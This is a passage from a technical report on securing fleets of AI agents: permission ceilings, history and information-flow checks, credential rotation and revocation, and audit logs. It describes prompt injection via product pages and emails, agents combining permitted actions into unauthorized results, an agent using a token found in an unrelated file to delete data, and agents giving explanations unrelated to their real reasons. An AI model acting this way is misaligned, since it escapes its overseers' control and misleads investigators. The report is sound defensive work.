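Progent's main tests also provide little evidence about how well outer limits work. On AgentDojo, the fixed rules allowed harmless reading tools and deliberately forbade nothing, and ASB had no fixed rules. The remaining successful attacks on ASB mostly used tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate tools. Rules written by people who knew which tools to trust stopped all of these attacks.

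For the example fleet, people could set a ceiling of ten entitlements for each of the 40 templates, and so have 400 to decide on and review. A model could then choose a few of the ten for each task. As long as software outside the agent enforces the ceiling, a bad choice would at worst give the agent all ten, which it would have all the time without the model.

Errors that block harmless steps are harder to contain. With Conseca, the agent completed 60% of tasks, compared with 70% without a policy, because Conseca sometimes blocked unnecessary but harmless steps and the agent couldn't find another way. The same drop in the example fleet would mean 20,000 more failed tasks a day. A better agent would recover more often, but the shop should test for this before it applies such policies everywhere.

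### Permitted actions with a forbidden result

Even with a perfect policy, a support agent can issue a permitted refund to a customer who doesn't deserve it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions, such as text on a product page that gets a shopping agent to prefer that product.

Permitted actions can also combine into something nobody authorized. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorizes the purchase of one item. The agent hands the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one, and each buys one. Each permission check was correct for the single request it evaluated. The two subagents that could together leak a confidential price are another example.

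A company can look for some of these combinations before it runs any agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes analysing how different agents' permissions might combine, and adding approvals or reducing access where the combination is dangerous. Noyan's design likewise includes a list of permissions that no agent may hold together. Checking templates instead of individual agents makes this manageable, because the example fleet has 780 pairs of templates but almost 8 million pairs of agents. Still, a static analysis finds only what could happen, and the shop can't ban every pair of agents that could leak something, because many of those pairs are useful.

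**History-based checks** cover earlier actions as well as the current request. A rule might bar an agent that has read confidential prices from emailing anyone outside the company for the rest of the task. Zhou and Zhang describe several such systems. One, Bounded Agents, records a session's history and budget and rejects forbidden combinations. Others search a graph of past events for dangerous patterns. For the double purchase, the simplest protection is a shared count. The first agent reserves the one permitted item before it orders, so the second finds none left.

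The shared count has to be current, because if both agents read a copy that is five seconds old, both may see one item left. The system must check the count and reserve the item in a single step, and handle requests against the same limit one at a time. It can't use the old copies that make Zanzibar fast. This shouldn't overwhelm the example fleet, because most tasks have separate histories that different servers can handle. If updating the history took as long as Ibrahim and Li's slowest median write, 9.4 milliseconds, a task with 40 calls would take about 0.4 seconds longer.

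Keeping the history accurate is harder. If a purchase request times out, the shop doesn't know whether the order went through. Ordinary software repeats the request with the same identification number so the seller can recognize a duplicate. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may instead change its plan, split the order or use another tool, so the new request won't match the old one. The system should then keep the item reserved until it finds out what happened. A history-based check also misses any action that doesn't pass through it, such as a command the agent runs directly on a laptop.

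**Information-flow checks** attach a label to each piece of information, such as "confidential" or "from an untrusted source", and pass the label on to whatever an agent produces from it. If one agent reads supplier 7's price and gives it to another agent, the label goes with it, and the email tool blocks the price from being sent to supplier 8. The rule doesn't have to list every sequence of agents and tools the price might pass through.

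Fides tracks such labels throughout an agent's work. CaMeL goes further and separates planning from data. One model writes the plan from the user's request alone, and an interpreter runs it while recording where each value came from. Text in a supplier's file can then provide a price but can't add a step to the plan.

Shi and colleagues, whose own system, Progent, is an alternative to CaMeL and Fides, describe the drawbacks of both. CaMeL requires developers to change the agent's internal design and reduces how much the agent gets done. Fides requires someone to label the data sources in advance. Labeling may be easier for a large fleet than for a small one, because the example fleet's 4,000 agents share the same 200 resources, and one label on a price database protects it from all of them.

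Labels also spread from one piece of information to the whole document. If a 20-page report includes one confidential price, a simple system treats the whole report as confidential and blocks its release. Somebody must have authority to remove the label, and Zhou and Zhang warn that a very short answer can authorize a lot. Answering "yes" when asked whether a draft may go outside the company can release everything in it. The system therefore has to check who gave the answer and whether that person may approve the release.

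## How can credentials be issued, replaced and withdrawn across a whole fleet?

Every check described so far works only if whoever presents a credential is still entitled to use it. If the example fleet's 24,000 credentials for outside services are all static, the shop has to replace them regularly and cancel any that may have been stolen.

### Replacing static keys

Companies usually rotate static keys on a schedule. To rotate the key that a support agent uses at the payment processor, the shop would take five steps:

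1. Create a second key while the first still works.
2. Distribute the new key to every place that stores the old one.
3. Switch the agents to the new key, which may mean restarting them, since many programs read their keys only at startup.
4. Confirm that nothing still uses the old key, by watching it for long enough to catch a job that runs once a month.
5. Retire the old key at the processor and check that it no longer works.

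Some services allow only one key at a time, so creating a new one cuts off every agent that hasn't received it. Distributing the new key misses any copy of the old one that nobody listed. If nobody retires the old key, it still works after the rotation. In 2023, Cloudflare failed to retire four credentials because it wrongly assumed they were unused.

Switching to new certificates is difficult even with good automation. *Failure to Revoke in 5 Days for 1962829*, a 2025 incident report from Microsoft PKI Services, the part of Microsoft that issues certificates, explains that Microsoft can renew certificates centrally and that many users adopt the new ones within 24 to 48 hours. Some users don't, and others have "pinned" the old certificate, so their software refuses any other.

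If the shop rotates all 24,000 credentials every 90 days, it rotates about 267 a day. If 0.5% of those rotations cause a fault, somebody has to repair more than one broken agent a day, or nearly 500 a year. Weekly rotation would cause about 17 faults a day. In an emergency, a rotation that was 99.5% complete would leave 120 stolen keys working. Even if every scheduled rotation succeeds, a key stolen at a random moment in a 90-day cycle works for another 45 days on average, far longer than the thief needed in the Drift case.

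### Credentials that expire within the hour

Organizations can instead avoid storing keys where agents run. The platform checks what is running on a machine, which is called *attestation*, and then issues a short-lived credential. The best-known software for this is SPIRE, which implements the SPIFFE standard.

*Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) describes two checks. First, a helper program on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is on. (SPIRE calls the helper an agent, but it contains no AI model.) Second, when the support agent starts and requests an identity, the helper queries the operating system and the software that schedules programs to find out what the process is and how it started. If the results match conditions the shop's administrators have set, the agent receives a certificate signed by the server. The certificates last an hour by default, according to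 the *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* from CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project. Uber's *Our Journey Adopting SPIFFE/SPIRE* reports that SPIRE pushes each replacement to the running program.

Replacing all 24,000 static credentials with hourly ones would mean issuing about seven a second, or ten if agents renewed after 40 minutes to leave a margin before expiry. The peak matters more than the average, because if the whole fleet restarted at once, 24,000 requests would arrive together, and a service that could issue 100 credentials a second would need four minutes to answer them. Existing systems are large enough for this. LinkedIn, for example, runs five SPIRE servers in each cluster and supports up to 50,000 machines in each.

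Attestation works best inside one organization because, as South notes, it depends on knowing and controlling the infrastructure. The shop can't do that for a supplier's servers. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a rival design for agents, adds that SPIRE needs its own servers and that a SPIFFE identity used for a tool call has no counterpart in A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. Attestation also doesn't detect whether a malicious email has changed a support agent's behavior. The agent is still the same process on the same machine, so it still gets its next certificate.

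A thief can use a stolen short-lived token until it expires, unless the agent must also sign each request with a private key. This protection is called *proof of possession*, and NIST recommends an OAuth extension for it, DPoP (Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession). The token server writes a fingerprint of the matching public key into the token, and each signature covers the time and the address the agent is calling. A copied signature therefore works briefly at most, and only for the same address.

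Proof of possession would have made the Drift theft harder, but the attacker was inside the cloud environment that held the tokens and might have found the private keys there too. It also does not stop an intruder who controls the agent itself, because the agent will sign the intruder's requests.

### What websites show about automatic renewal

Far more websites already renew their credentials automatically than any fleet has agents. These credentials are certificates, which prove a site's identity to browsers. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, has made them valid for 90 days since 2015. Its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* explains that this was short enough to encourage automation but long enough for people to renew by hand.

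*Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026), a crawl of popular sites, found that 77% of certificates had 90-day lifetimes. Only about 15% lasted longer than 200 days, the maximum that industry rules have allowed for new certificates since March 2026. That maximum will fall to 47 days in March 2029. Let's Encrypt already offers optional six-day certificates and will shorten its standard ones to 45 days in February 2028.

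Let's Encrypt warns in *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* that software set to renew certificates every 60 days will fail once they last only 45 days. It recommends renewing two-thirds of the way through each certificate's lifetime.

This is good evidence that automatic renewal works for hundreds of thousands of independent owners, many of them without a security team. It is weaker evidence for hourly credentials, since only 0.3% of the certificates Helme found lasted 47 days or less. SPIRE's users provide better evidence for those. The web's experience also provides little evidence about API keys. A browser accepts a site's new certificate because it trusts the issuer, so only the site has to change anything. With an API key, the shop and the outside service both have to change, and a mistake by either locks the agent out.

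### Services that accept only a fixed key

Hourly credentials don't help with an outside service that accepts only a static key. NIST warns about permanent keys but doesn't list the services that require them, so the organization has to ask each supplier whether it accepts OAuth tokens, how narrow their permissions can be and whether two keys can work at once.

For the rest, the shop can keep the key on an *intermediary*, a server that holds it so that the agent never sees it. The support agent sends a refund request to the intermediary and proves its identity with its own hourly credential. The intermediary checks the shop's rules, adds the payment processor's key and forwards the request. Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter version called SUDP, in which a user approves one exact operation. A custodian that holds the credentials then carries out only that operation, so an approval to pay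 a supplier 400 euros can't be used to pay 4,000.

An intermediary also reduces the amount of rotation. If all instances of a template can share their six outside keys, the shop has 240 keys to rotate instead of 24,000, or fewer than three a day. The shop can still cut off one instance at the intermediary without changing the key for the others. But the outside service's log no longer shows which instance acted, so the shop depends on the intermediary's log, and a thief who breaks into the intermediary gets every key. An intermediary also protects only the keys that the agents can't reach some other way. PocketOS's agent found its token in an unrelated file, and an intermediary would have made no difference while that file was there.

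### How long a revoked agent keeps working

An agent in the example fleet makes 2,000 calls a day, or about 83 an hour. Suppose the shop revokes the agent's access one second after the agent receives a one-hour token. If services check only the token's expiry time, the agent can make up to 83 more calls. The figures below are for one agent at its average speed, and the rates are for the whole fleet.

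| Method | Further calls after revocation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly token, checked only for expiry | Up to 83 | 7 issues a second |
| Five-minute token, checked only for expiry | Up to 7 | 80 issues a second |
| Token that allows ten calls | Up to 10 | About 9 renewals a second |
| Live check at every call | Usually none | 93 checks a second, and no call works without an answer |
| Pushed signal that arrives within five seconds | Usually none | A gateway that misses the signal keeps accepting calls |

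The faster an agent works, the more calls it can make after its access is revoked. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) calculates this number by multiplying the agent's speed by its token's lifetime. With a one-minute token, a person who makes one request a second could make 60, while an agent that makes 100 a second could make 6,000. Parakhin, who works at the identity company Okta, simulated the fast agent under four methods of cutting off access. It made 6,000 further calls when only expiry stopped it, 2,400 when it checked its permission periodically, 500 when revocation was pushed as a signal, and 50 when its token was limited to 50 uses. These results follow directly from the delays and limits Parakhin chose, so they illustrate the arithmetic and don't measure any real system.

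A use limit caps the number of calls an agent can make with a credential, however fast the agent works. But the limit applies to each credential separately, so an agent with six credentials has six allowances. A slow agent could also keep its unused calls for weeks, so the credential still needs an expiry time. Even a limit of one call wouldn't prevent a disaster that takes a single call, as the deletion at PocketOS did.

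Live checks seem to solve the problem as long as the answers are correct, and 93 a second is a light load. Browsers and other programs can check published lists of revoked certificates, but in June 2026 a database fault left recent entries out of some of those lists (Let's Encrypt's *2026.06.03 CRLs Temporarily Missing Revoked Serials* (2026)). A program that checked during that time could have accepted a revoked certificate as valid.

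Revocation lists can also grow too long to use. Microsoft's 2025 incident began with a typing error in a policy document. Under industry rules, the company had five days to revoke every certificate issued under that document, and about 75.4 million were still valid. Revoking them all at once would have produced lists of more than 600 megabytes, causing some programs to time out or refuse valid certificates. Microsoft instead planned to revoke them in weekly batches from May to November, and expected many to expire before they were due to be revoked.

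More than 90% of those certificates were no longer in use because their owners had deleted them or a newer version had replaced them. With shorter lifetimes, most would already have expired and needed no revocation. APNIC's *Ten years of Let's Encrypt* (2026), a post on the blog of the Asia-Pacific internet registry, makes the same argument for shorter lifetimes in general. Microsoft could issue certificates by the tens of millions but couldn't withdraw them at that rate, so a company should test both issuance and withdrawal before relying on them.

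### When the signal arrives but the gateway doesn't act

The token server can send the gateways a signal when a credential is no longer valid, and they reject it from then on. This avoids both long lists and constant checks, but it is hard to know when every gateway has started rejecting the credential.

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested revocation on 16 machines in Amazon's cloud. The identity server sent each revocation to two receivers, and each receiver passed it on to four gateways. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still accepted the message, stored it and reported success, but 112 of 225 calls went through after the revocation. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and on a second set of machines. When the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused every call.

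The figure of 112 in 225 reflects how many calls the researchers had assigned to the four isolated gateways, so it doesn't predict how often this happens. It does show that receipt of the message is the wrong test of whether a revocation has worked. In a further experiment, a working AI agent carried out ten file and database tasks. Gateways that had received the revocation refused all 31 later calls. When the signal reached only the receivers, the agent made 344 more calls, which produced 145 changes to files or data.

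Liu and colleagues would call a revocation complete only when every gateway on a fixed list has confirmed it and independent checks of the files and databases find no forbidden change during a set period. The shop can do this for its own gateways, but it won't notice if a gateway left off the list hasn't confirmed. It also needs a rule for gateways it can't reach. The safest rule is that a gateway refuses calls after, say, a minute without contact from the token server, though this interrupts legitimate agents whenever the network fails.

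### Withdrawing one delegation

Revocation is more complicated when agents pass authority to one another. Suppose Ana's planner and a colleague's planner use the same translation agent, and the shop cancels Ana's order. The shop should withdraw the authority her planner delegated without affecting the colleague's work. A system that cancels the translator and every agent below it would interrupt that work. A system that can cancel only agents in the shop's own directory would miss a dictionary agent at another company if the translator had passed Ana's authority to it.

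Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the right result on a graph of delegations like Ibrahim and Li's. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path leads to it from a trusted starting point. When someone withdraws a link *e* from the graph *G*, the agents that should lose authority are

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*),

that is, those that were reachable before and aren't afterwards. The translator stays reachable through the colleague's planner, so it keeps working. The dictionary agent loses its authority if every path to it went through the link that the shop withdrew.

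The researchers recorded 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for combining agents. The runs covered 25 combinations of workflow and input, and 13 of these had at least one shared agent, meaning one with authority from more than one source. In 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another valid source, VERA kept the agent every time and the ordinary cascade removed it every time. This result was guaranteed because VERA's own definition was the standard of correctness. The test is more useful for showing that shared agents were common, although the researchers designed these workflows themselves.

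When a company withdraws several links at once, as it would in an emergency, it has to calculate the effect of all the withdrawals together. If the shop withdraws both planners' delegations but works out the effect of each separately, the translator keeps its access, because each calculation leaves the other link in place. In random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of nearly 40,000 cases.

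The calculation took about 2 milliseconds for a graph of 2,000 agents, and checking the signatures that prove the result took just under half a second. Gateways do that once per revocation, not at every call. But VERA doesn't deliver the revocation to them, so the problem of the isolated gateway remains. It also assumes that one valid path is enough. If a payment needs authority from both Ana and her manager, the shop would need a different rule, because losing either authority should stop the payment.

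### Unfinished work and copied data

When Ana's delegation ends, the translator may still hold half of her work, and it still has the colleague's authority to use the translation tools. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), written at the company Accentrust, proposes letting shared work continue only after an explicit switch to authority that doesn't depend on the withdrawn grant.

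Work that an agent has already handed to another system is harder to stop. Suppose Ana's planner has reserved stock with a supplier and queued a message to confirm the order that evening. The shop cancels the task, receives an acknowledgement, revokes the planner's token and sees that its process has ended. But the message is still in the queue, and another program will confirm the order. Zhu and Wang point out that both MCP and A2A treat cancellation as a request, so an acknowledgement doesn't prove that the work has stopped.

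Their solution begins by ending Ana's original grant, after which nobody can issue new authority under it. Every system that can produce a lasting effect then installs a "fence", a rule that refuses any operation still relying on that grant. Finally, the shop accounts for each message that was passing between systems at the time. If any report is missing, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer doesn't make it a success. In their tests, cancellation alone let a late operation through in both runs, and so did ending the grant without a fence. Adding the fence blocked it. The tests involved no real outside services, and a supplier whose system has no fence can't give the shop this assurance, so the shop would have to phone and ask.

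Withdrawing a credential does not stop an agent from rereading data it has already copied. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested a similar problem in five systems that store long-term memories for agents. They gave each system an old policy, such as one allowing software to go live after a single review, and the stricter policy that replaced it. None reliably enforced the withdrawal of the old policy. Two returned both policies and always ranked the old one higher, and the agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

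That experiment concerned outdated facts, not lost access, but the remedy is similar. Shen and colleagues built a guard that checks whether a record is still valid each time an agent reads it. For access rights, the shop's memory system would have to record each fact's source and check whether the agent may still read that source. In a reply to NIST's August post, Atsign wrote that its own product can withdraw data it has already delivered, but even if it can, any copies made elsewhere would remain.

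### Stopping the whole fleet

After a bad update to a shared tool, the shop may have to stop all 4,000 agents, which together make about 5,600 calls a minute. It should stop issuing credentials first, or the agents will replace the ones it revokes. It can then block all agents at the gateways and at the intermediary that holds the keys to outside services, pause the queues, and collect confirmations. If the agents hold their own static keys instead, the shop has to cancel 24,000 of them at the services that issued them.

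An organization should be able to stop agents without deleting them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes suspended agents from retired ones and keeps the records of both. Investigators will need those records, and most of the stopped agents will probably have done nothing wrong and can resume work.

The system that issues credentials also has to be separate from the one that withdraws them. In May 2026, Let's Encrypt temporarily stopped issuing certificates after finding that some of its intermediate certificates broke an industry rule. Let's Encrypt's *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026) reports that revocation kept working for the affected certificates. A company whose only emergency switch turned off its entire identity service might also lose the means to tell gateways which credentials to refuse.

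Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, requires certificate issuers to rehearse a mass revocation every year. Let's Encrypt's *2026 Mass Revocation Simulation* (2026) describes one such exercise. Staff invented a rule violation, stopped issuing certificates in a test system, identified the certificates affected by the violation, and prepared to tell the software that uses them to renew at once. They revoked nothing in the live system. The shop could run a similar exercise on a test copy of its fleet and measure how long it takes for every agent's calls to fail.

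### When the issuing service fails

Moving from static keys to short-lived credentials makes the issuing service a prime target, because a thief with its signing key can create an identity for any agent, while a stolen API key gives only that key's access. LinkedIn keeps its root key in hardware designed to prevent copying. An intruder who controls the server and can use the hardware to sign doesn't need to copy the key, so an organization also needs to limit who can administer the server and to record every credential it issues.

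The service can also stop. On July 21, 2025, Let's Encrypt could not issue certificates normally for 7 hours and 47 minutes. Its *2025.07.21 Complete API outage* (2025) traces this to an upgrade of four servers that look up internet addresses. A wrong setting made each upgraded server pass its queries to one of the others or to a server that no longer existed. When staff upgraded the last of the four, all of them stopped answering queries about outside addresses. The fault also disabled some of the monitoring tools that engineers needed to find it.

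Few website visitors would have noticed the outage. DigitalOcean's *Let's Encrypt SSL Provisioning* (2025), a notice from a cloud company that uses the service, reported problems creating certificates but not with existing ones. A site that renews its 90-day certificate after 60 days has 30 days to get a new one before the old one expires. With one-hour tokens, every agent in the example fleet would have lost its access within an hour and been idle for almost seven more.

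More servers help if they fail separately. Indeed's *Secure Workload Identity with SPIRE and OIDC* describes running several SPIRE servers in each cluster. One server can then fail without an outage, and losing all the servers in a cluster affects only the programs in that cluster. Let's Encrypt had more than one data center, but they all depended on the same four address servers. It has since planned to give each data center its own address servers.

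The shop can also renew tokens early. If agents replace their hourly tokens every ten minutes, each has at least 50 minutes left, enough to outlast the 45-minute outage in Let's Encrypt's *2025.12.16 ACME API Outage* (2025). The shop would then have to issue 40 tokens a second. Eight-hour tokens renewed just as often would have outlasted the July outage too, but if only expiry could stop an agent, it might make 667 calls after the shop revoked it. With pushed signals or live checks, the shop can use longer tokens without accepting that risk in normal conditions. It still has to decide what gateways do when the signals or checks stop, and this can vary by action. A support agent might keep reading order records for an hour, while refunds wait until the service is back.

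## How large do the audit logs get, and can they show who did what?

After the shop stops a misbehaving agent, somebody has to find out what it did. Suppose a support agent deleted a customer's record from the database at 14:32 while merging two accounts. That deletion can leave traces in four places.

| Record | Source | Contents | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Gateway | Agent, tool, customer record, time | Whether the deletion went through |
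| Authorization decision | Policy engine | Allowed or refused, and under which version of which rule | What happened next |
| Resource's own record | Database | The record that changed and the login that changed it | The agent, if the gateway uses its own login |
| Transcript | Platform that runs the model | Text the model read and wrote, and its tool calls | Actions by other programs |

The database's own record is the best evidence that the deletion happened. If the gateway log has no matching request, something reached the database by another route, perhaps with a stolen password. An investigator can notice this only if the shop keeps both logs.

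### Volume and cost

We assume that each of the fleet's 8 million daily tool calls produces a request, a decision and a database entry of 1.5 kB each, and that each of its 200,000 tasks has a 100 kB transcript.

| Type | Number per day | GB per day | TB per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log entries | 24 million | 36 | 13.1 |
| Transcripts | 200,000 | 20 | 7.3 |
| Total | – | 56 | 20.4 |

A year of this would fit on one large hard drive, before backups. The transcript size is the least certain part of the estimate, since 100 kB allows only 2.5 kB for each call, and an agent that reads long documents will need far more. Transcripts also grow if the platform saves every request in full instead of saving each message once. A model usually receives the whole conversation again at every step, so over a task's 40 requests the first message would be stored 40 times. The average transcript would then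 grow to about 2 MB and the fleet's daily total to 400 GB.

Storing logs costs much less than indexing them so that staff can search them within seconds. For illustration, suppose that storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte per month and that indexing costs $2 per gigabyte added, including six months of searching. Keeping a year of logs would then cost about $4,900 a year, and indexing all of them would cost about $41,000 a year. Actual prices depend on the supplier and the contract, but even at ten times these prices, storage and indexing together would cost about $115 per agent per year.

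A 2021 rule required US federal agencies to keep logs for 30 months, according to *M-26-14*, a brochure from Splunk, which sells log-analysis software. Vought (2026), who directs the White House budget office, replaced that rule in May with *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*. He wrote that keeping "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility" was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. However, an agency has to log its whole network, and AI agents' tool calls would be a small part of those logs.

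### One deletion in three logs

How much an investigator can learn about the missing customer record depends on whose identity the agent used. Suppose Marta, a support employee, asked the agent to merge the two accounts.

| Identity | Log entry at 14:32:07 | Who could have done it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared account | `agents-prod` deleted record 30418 | Any of 4,000 agents, or anyone else with the key |
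| User's login | `marta` deleted record 30418 | Marta, her agent, or a thief with her login |
| Delegated identity | `support-57`, for `marta`, task 20931, deleted record 30418 | That agent instance, or a thief with its credential |

With the shared account, the investigator has to use the time of the deletion to narrow down which agent made the call. The fleet makes about 93 calls a second, so if the clocks could be off by a second either way, roughly 190 calls could match. Few of those would be deletions, and searching the transcripts for "30418" would probably find the right agent. If no transcript mentions the record, most likely a person or another program used the key.

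If the agent uses Marta's login, the investigator can conclude only that somebody or something used it, not that she deleted the record. The log entry looks the same whether she or the agent made the call, and if the agent ran on her laptop, even the network address would match. The log is more misleading in this case because it seems to show clearly who acted.

The delegated identity, from a token naming both Marta and the agent, supports a much narrower conclusion. The investigator can use the task number to find Marta's request and about 120 log entries from the task's 40 calls. Because she asked for a merger, the deletion looks like a mistake in legitimate work. If she had only asked where a parcel was, the investigator would look in the transcript for a planted instruction. The entry doesn't prove that Marta wanted the record deleted or rule out a stolen credential, although theft is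 less likely if the agent has to sign each request with a private key.

Many companies probably can't produce the third kind of entry. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organizations can't clearly tell agents' activity from people's. For agents, 52% use workload identities, 43% use shared service accounts, and 31% allow human identities, with some organizations using more than one. The survey had only 228 responses, and Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for it and helped write the questions. The 43% figure for shared accounts is close to the one for shared API keys that Otsuka and colleagues cite, though the questions differ.

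### What companies say they can audit

Illumio, which sells software that divides networks into segments to contain intruders, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets. The figures below come from *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Mirko Zorz, October 2026) and *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026).

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
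| Claim visibility into how AI systems access data and systems | 84% |
| Can fully see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% |
| Let AI make decisions that needed human approval a year ago | 70% |
| Deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards | 62% |
| Had at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year | 76% |
| AI made a recommendation that would have created a security risk | 35% |
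| An agent or tool connected to systems without security approval | 26% |
| AI accessed data it should not have reached | 24% |
| AI produced or triggered an unauthorized action | 24% |
| Use AI in security operations | 67% |
| Would let AI run security investigations without human review | 32% |
| Would let AI deploy code changes without supervision | 29% |
| Would let AI grant or revoke access without supervision | 26% |
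| Accept more cyber risk than 12 months ago | 56% |
| Think agents need fundamentally different controls from ordinary software | 82% |
| Think limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat | 69% |
| Name explicitly permitted actions as one of their two main controls | 25% |
| Think frontier AI has made network segmentation more important | 27% |

Of the 56% who accept more risk, 47% let AI act autonomously in live systems, which is about a quarter of the whole sample.

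At least 35% of respondents must have said both that they had visibility and that they couldn't audit every action. Both answers may be true, since a company can know which databases its agents use without being able to trace each call, and a single unlogged agent on a laptop means it can't audit every action.

The share of companies that can audit everything their agents do may be lower than 49%. A company can't do this if it can't distinguish agents from people, so the Cloud Security Alliance's figure on that problem would put the share at no more than 32%. The two surveys asked different people, but both relied on what respondents believed about their own systems. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents, yet 82% had discovered unknown ones in the past year. Some may have found them because they searched well.

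The incident figures have a similar problem, because a company without good logs may never learn that an agent read the wrong file. But the 76% also includes bad recommendations that people may not have followed. Lagonsin doesn't name a polling firm or give survey dates. Illumio also sells a product that limits what agents can reach, so it has an interest in the conclusion that companies should do this. The finding that only 27% think segmentation has become more important is less convenient for Illumio, and so a little more believable.

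Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), a survey of 1,253 cybersecurity professionals published by the security vendor Netskope, found that 91% learn what an agent did only after it has acted. Any audit log records actions after they happen, so a company that wants to prevent a deletion needs a check before the agent's call runs.

### Joining records from several companies

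Suppose the support agent also refunds Marta's customer through an outside payment processor. The shop's log has the task number, and the processor's log has a payment number and the name of the shop's API key. Neither log connects the payment to Marta's request. The simplest solution is for the shop's gateway to save the payment number next to the task number when the processor replies. The gateway could also send the task number with the request, if the processor has a field for it.

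This becomes harder when the work passes through several companies. If an outside translation agent hires a dictionary agent at a third company, the shop may not know that the third company is involved. The shop's investigator has to ask the translation company for records, which may use other names for the same agents and may already have expired. Otsuka and colleagues call the lack of a deployed standard for verifying such chains the central accountability gap. Without such a standard, an investigator can put the records in a plausible order but can't prove that each agent was authorized by the one before it.

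Sometimes the chain doesn't start with an identifiable person or company. South describes a method that MCP has used to let programs connect to new tool servers, in which any program can register itself and receive an identifier. An administrator doesn't have to approve each connection, but the identifier need not be tied to a real developer or company. A log of these identifiers can show that the same program made two requests, but not who is responsible for the program.

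Audit logs also need accurate clocks to show the order of events. Vought's memo requires federal agencies to synchronize their logs' timestamps with a traceable source. A slow clock can make a payment appear to precede the request for it, and at 93 calls a second, even a small error puts many entries in the wrong order.

### Detecting changes to the log

An intruder who deletes a customer's record may also want to delete the log entry. A *tamper-evident log* makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint and gives a completely different one if a single character changes. For each new entry *e*ₙ, the logging server computes

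*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ),

where H is the hash function and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous entry's fingerprint. If somebody alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one.

An intruder who controls the server could recalculate every fingerprint after the change, so the shop needs to send the latest fingerprint somewhere the intruder can't reach, such as an auditor's system. If it does this every minute, an intruder can rewrite at most the last minute of the log undetected. Checking a long chain is slow, but the server can arrange the fingerprints in a tree, with each one computed from the two below it. An auditor can then check one of the day's 24 million entries with about 25 fingerprints, which is less than a kilobyte of data.

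Vought's memo requires agencies to hash their logs regularly by about mid-2027. Hashing protects entries only after the server has written them. An intruder who controls the gateway can still write false entries with valid hashes, or write nothing. Comparing the gateway's log with the database's own record can expose false and missing entries if different administrators control the two systems. For the same reason, an agent should not write its own audit entries.

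### The agent's explanation

The reason an agent gives in the transcript, such as "I deleted the duplicate because Marta confirmed that it was no longer needed," may not be why it acted. A model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice, or leave out a planted instruction that influenced it. If an investigator asks the agent afterwards, the answer is even weaker evidence, because the model writes a new explanation from the text available to it and can't look up the calculations behind its earlier choice.

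Other parts of the transcript are much better evidence than the agent's own explanation, because the platform independently recorded which emails the agent read and which calls it made. The investigator can check whether Marta's confirmation exists. If a suspicious email came just before the deletion, the investigator can rerun the task on a test copy, say 20 times with the email and 20 times without it. Several runs are necessary because the same input can produce different outputs. If the agent deletes the record in 15 runs with the email and in none without it, the email very probably caused the deletion, even if the agent gives a different reason.

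The same caution applies to AI that analyzes logs. In August, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an architecture for federal logging. Zeljka Zorz (2026), in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, reports that the architecture treats AI output as derived data, not as an authoritative record of events. Agencies should keep AI summaries linked to the original entries so that somebody can check or challenge them.

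### What smaller logs lose

A company can save money by filtering, sampling or deleting its logs, but each method loses some of the evidence.

A common filter keeps changes and drops reads, since reads are usually far more numerous. The shop would still see Marta's deletion, but a theft that only copied data would not appear in the log. Such a filter would have hidden most of the Drift theft.

Sampling is good for estimating how often something happens but poor for investigating one event. If the shop keeps one call in 100 at random, it has a 1% chance of recording the deletion. A theft that takes 1,000 calls will almost certainly appear in the sample, but about 990 of the calls will be missing, so the shop can't tell which customers to notify. Sampling individual calls also breaks up tasks, and a task of 40 calls has a 67% chance of not appearing in the sample at all. Keeping every call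 from one task in 100 instead gives the shop 2,000 complete tasks a day to study, which is more useful for finding common faults.

A company that keeps logs for only a short time can't trace a slow attack back to its start. The Drift attacker first got into Salesloft's systems about five months before Salesloft revoked the stolen tokens. By then, a company that kept logs for 90 days would have had no record of how such an intrusion began.

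CISA recommends deciding which logs must stay searchable, which can move to cheaper storage, and which need protection from any change. It also warns against keeping logs only in an analytics product. Such products often shorten or reformat entries as they arrive, and the lost details may matter later. The example fleet could keep all its log entries for a year in 13.1 TB and its transcripts for 30 days in another 0.6 TB. At the assumed prices, leaving the transcripts out of the index would save about $15,000 a year.

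### Private information in transcripts

Deleting transcripts early saves money, and it also protects sensitive information. A log entry can identify a customer by number, but a transcript may contain her complaint, address and the illness that made her return a product. It may also contain passwords and keys. Some of Cloudflare's customers pasted these into support requests, and people are likely to do the same in conversations with agents.

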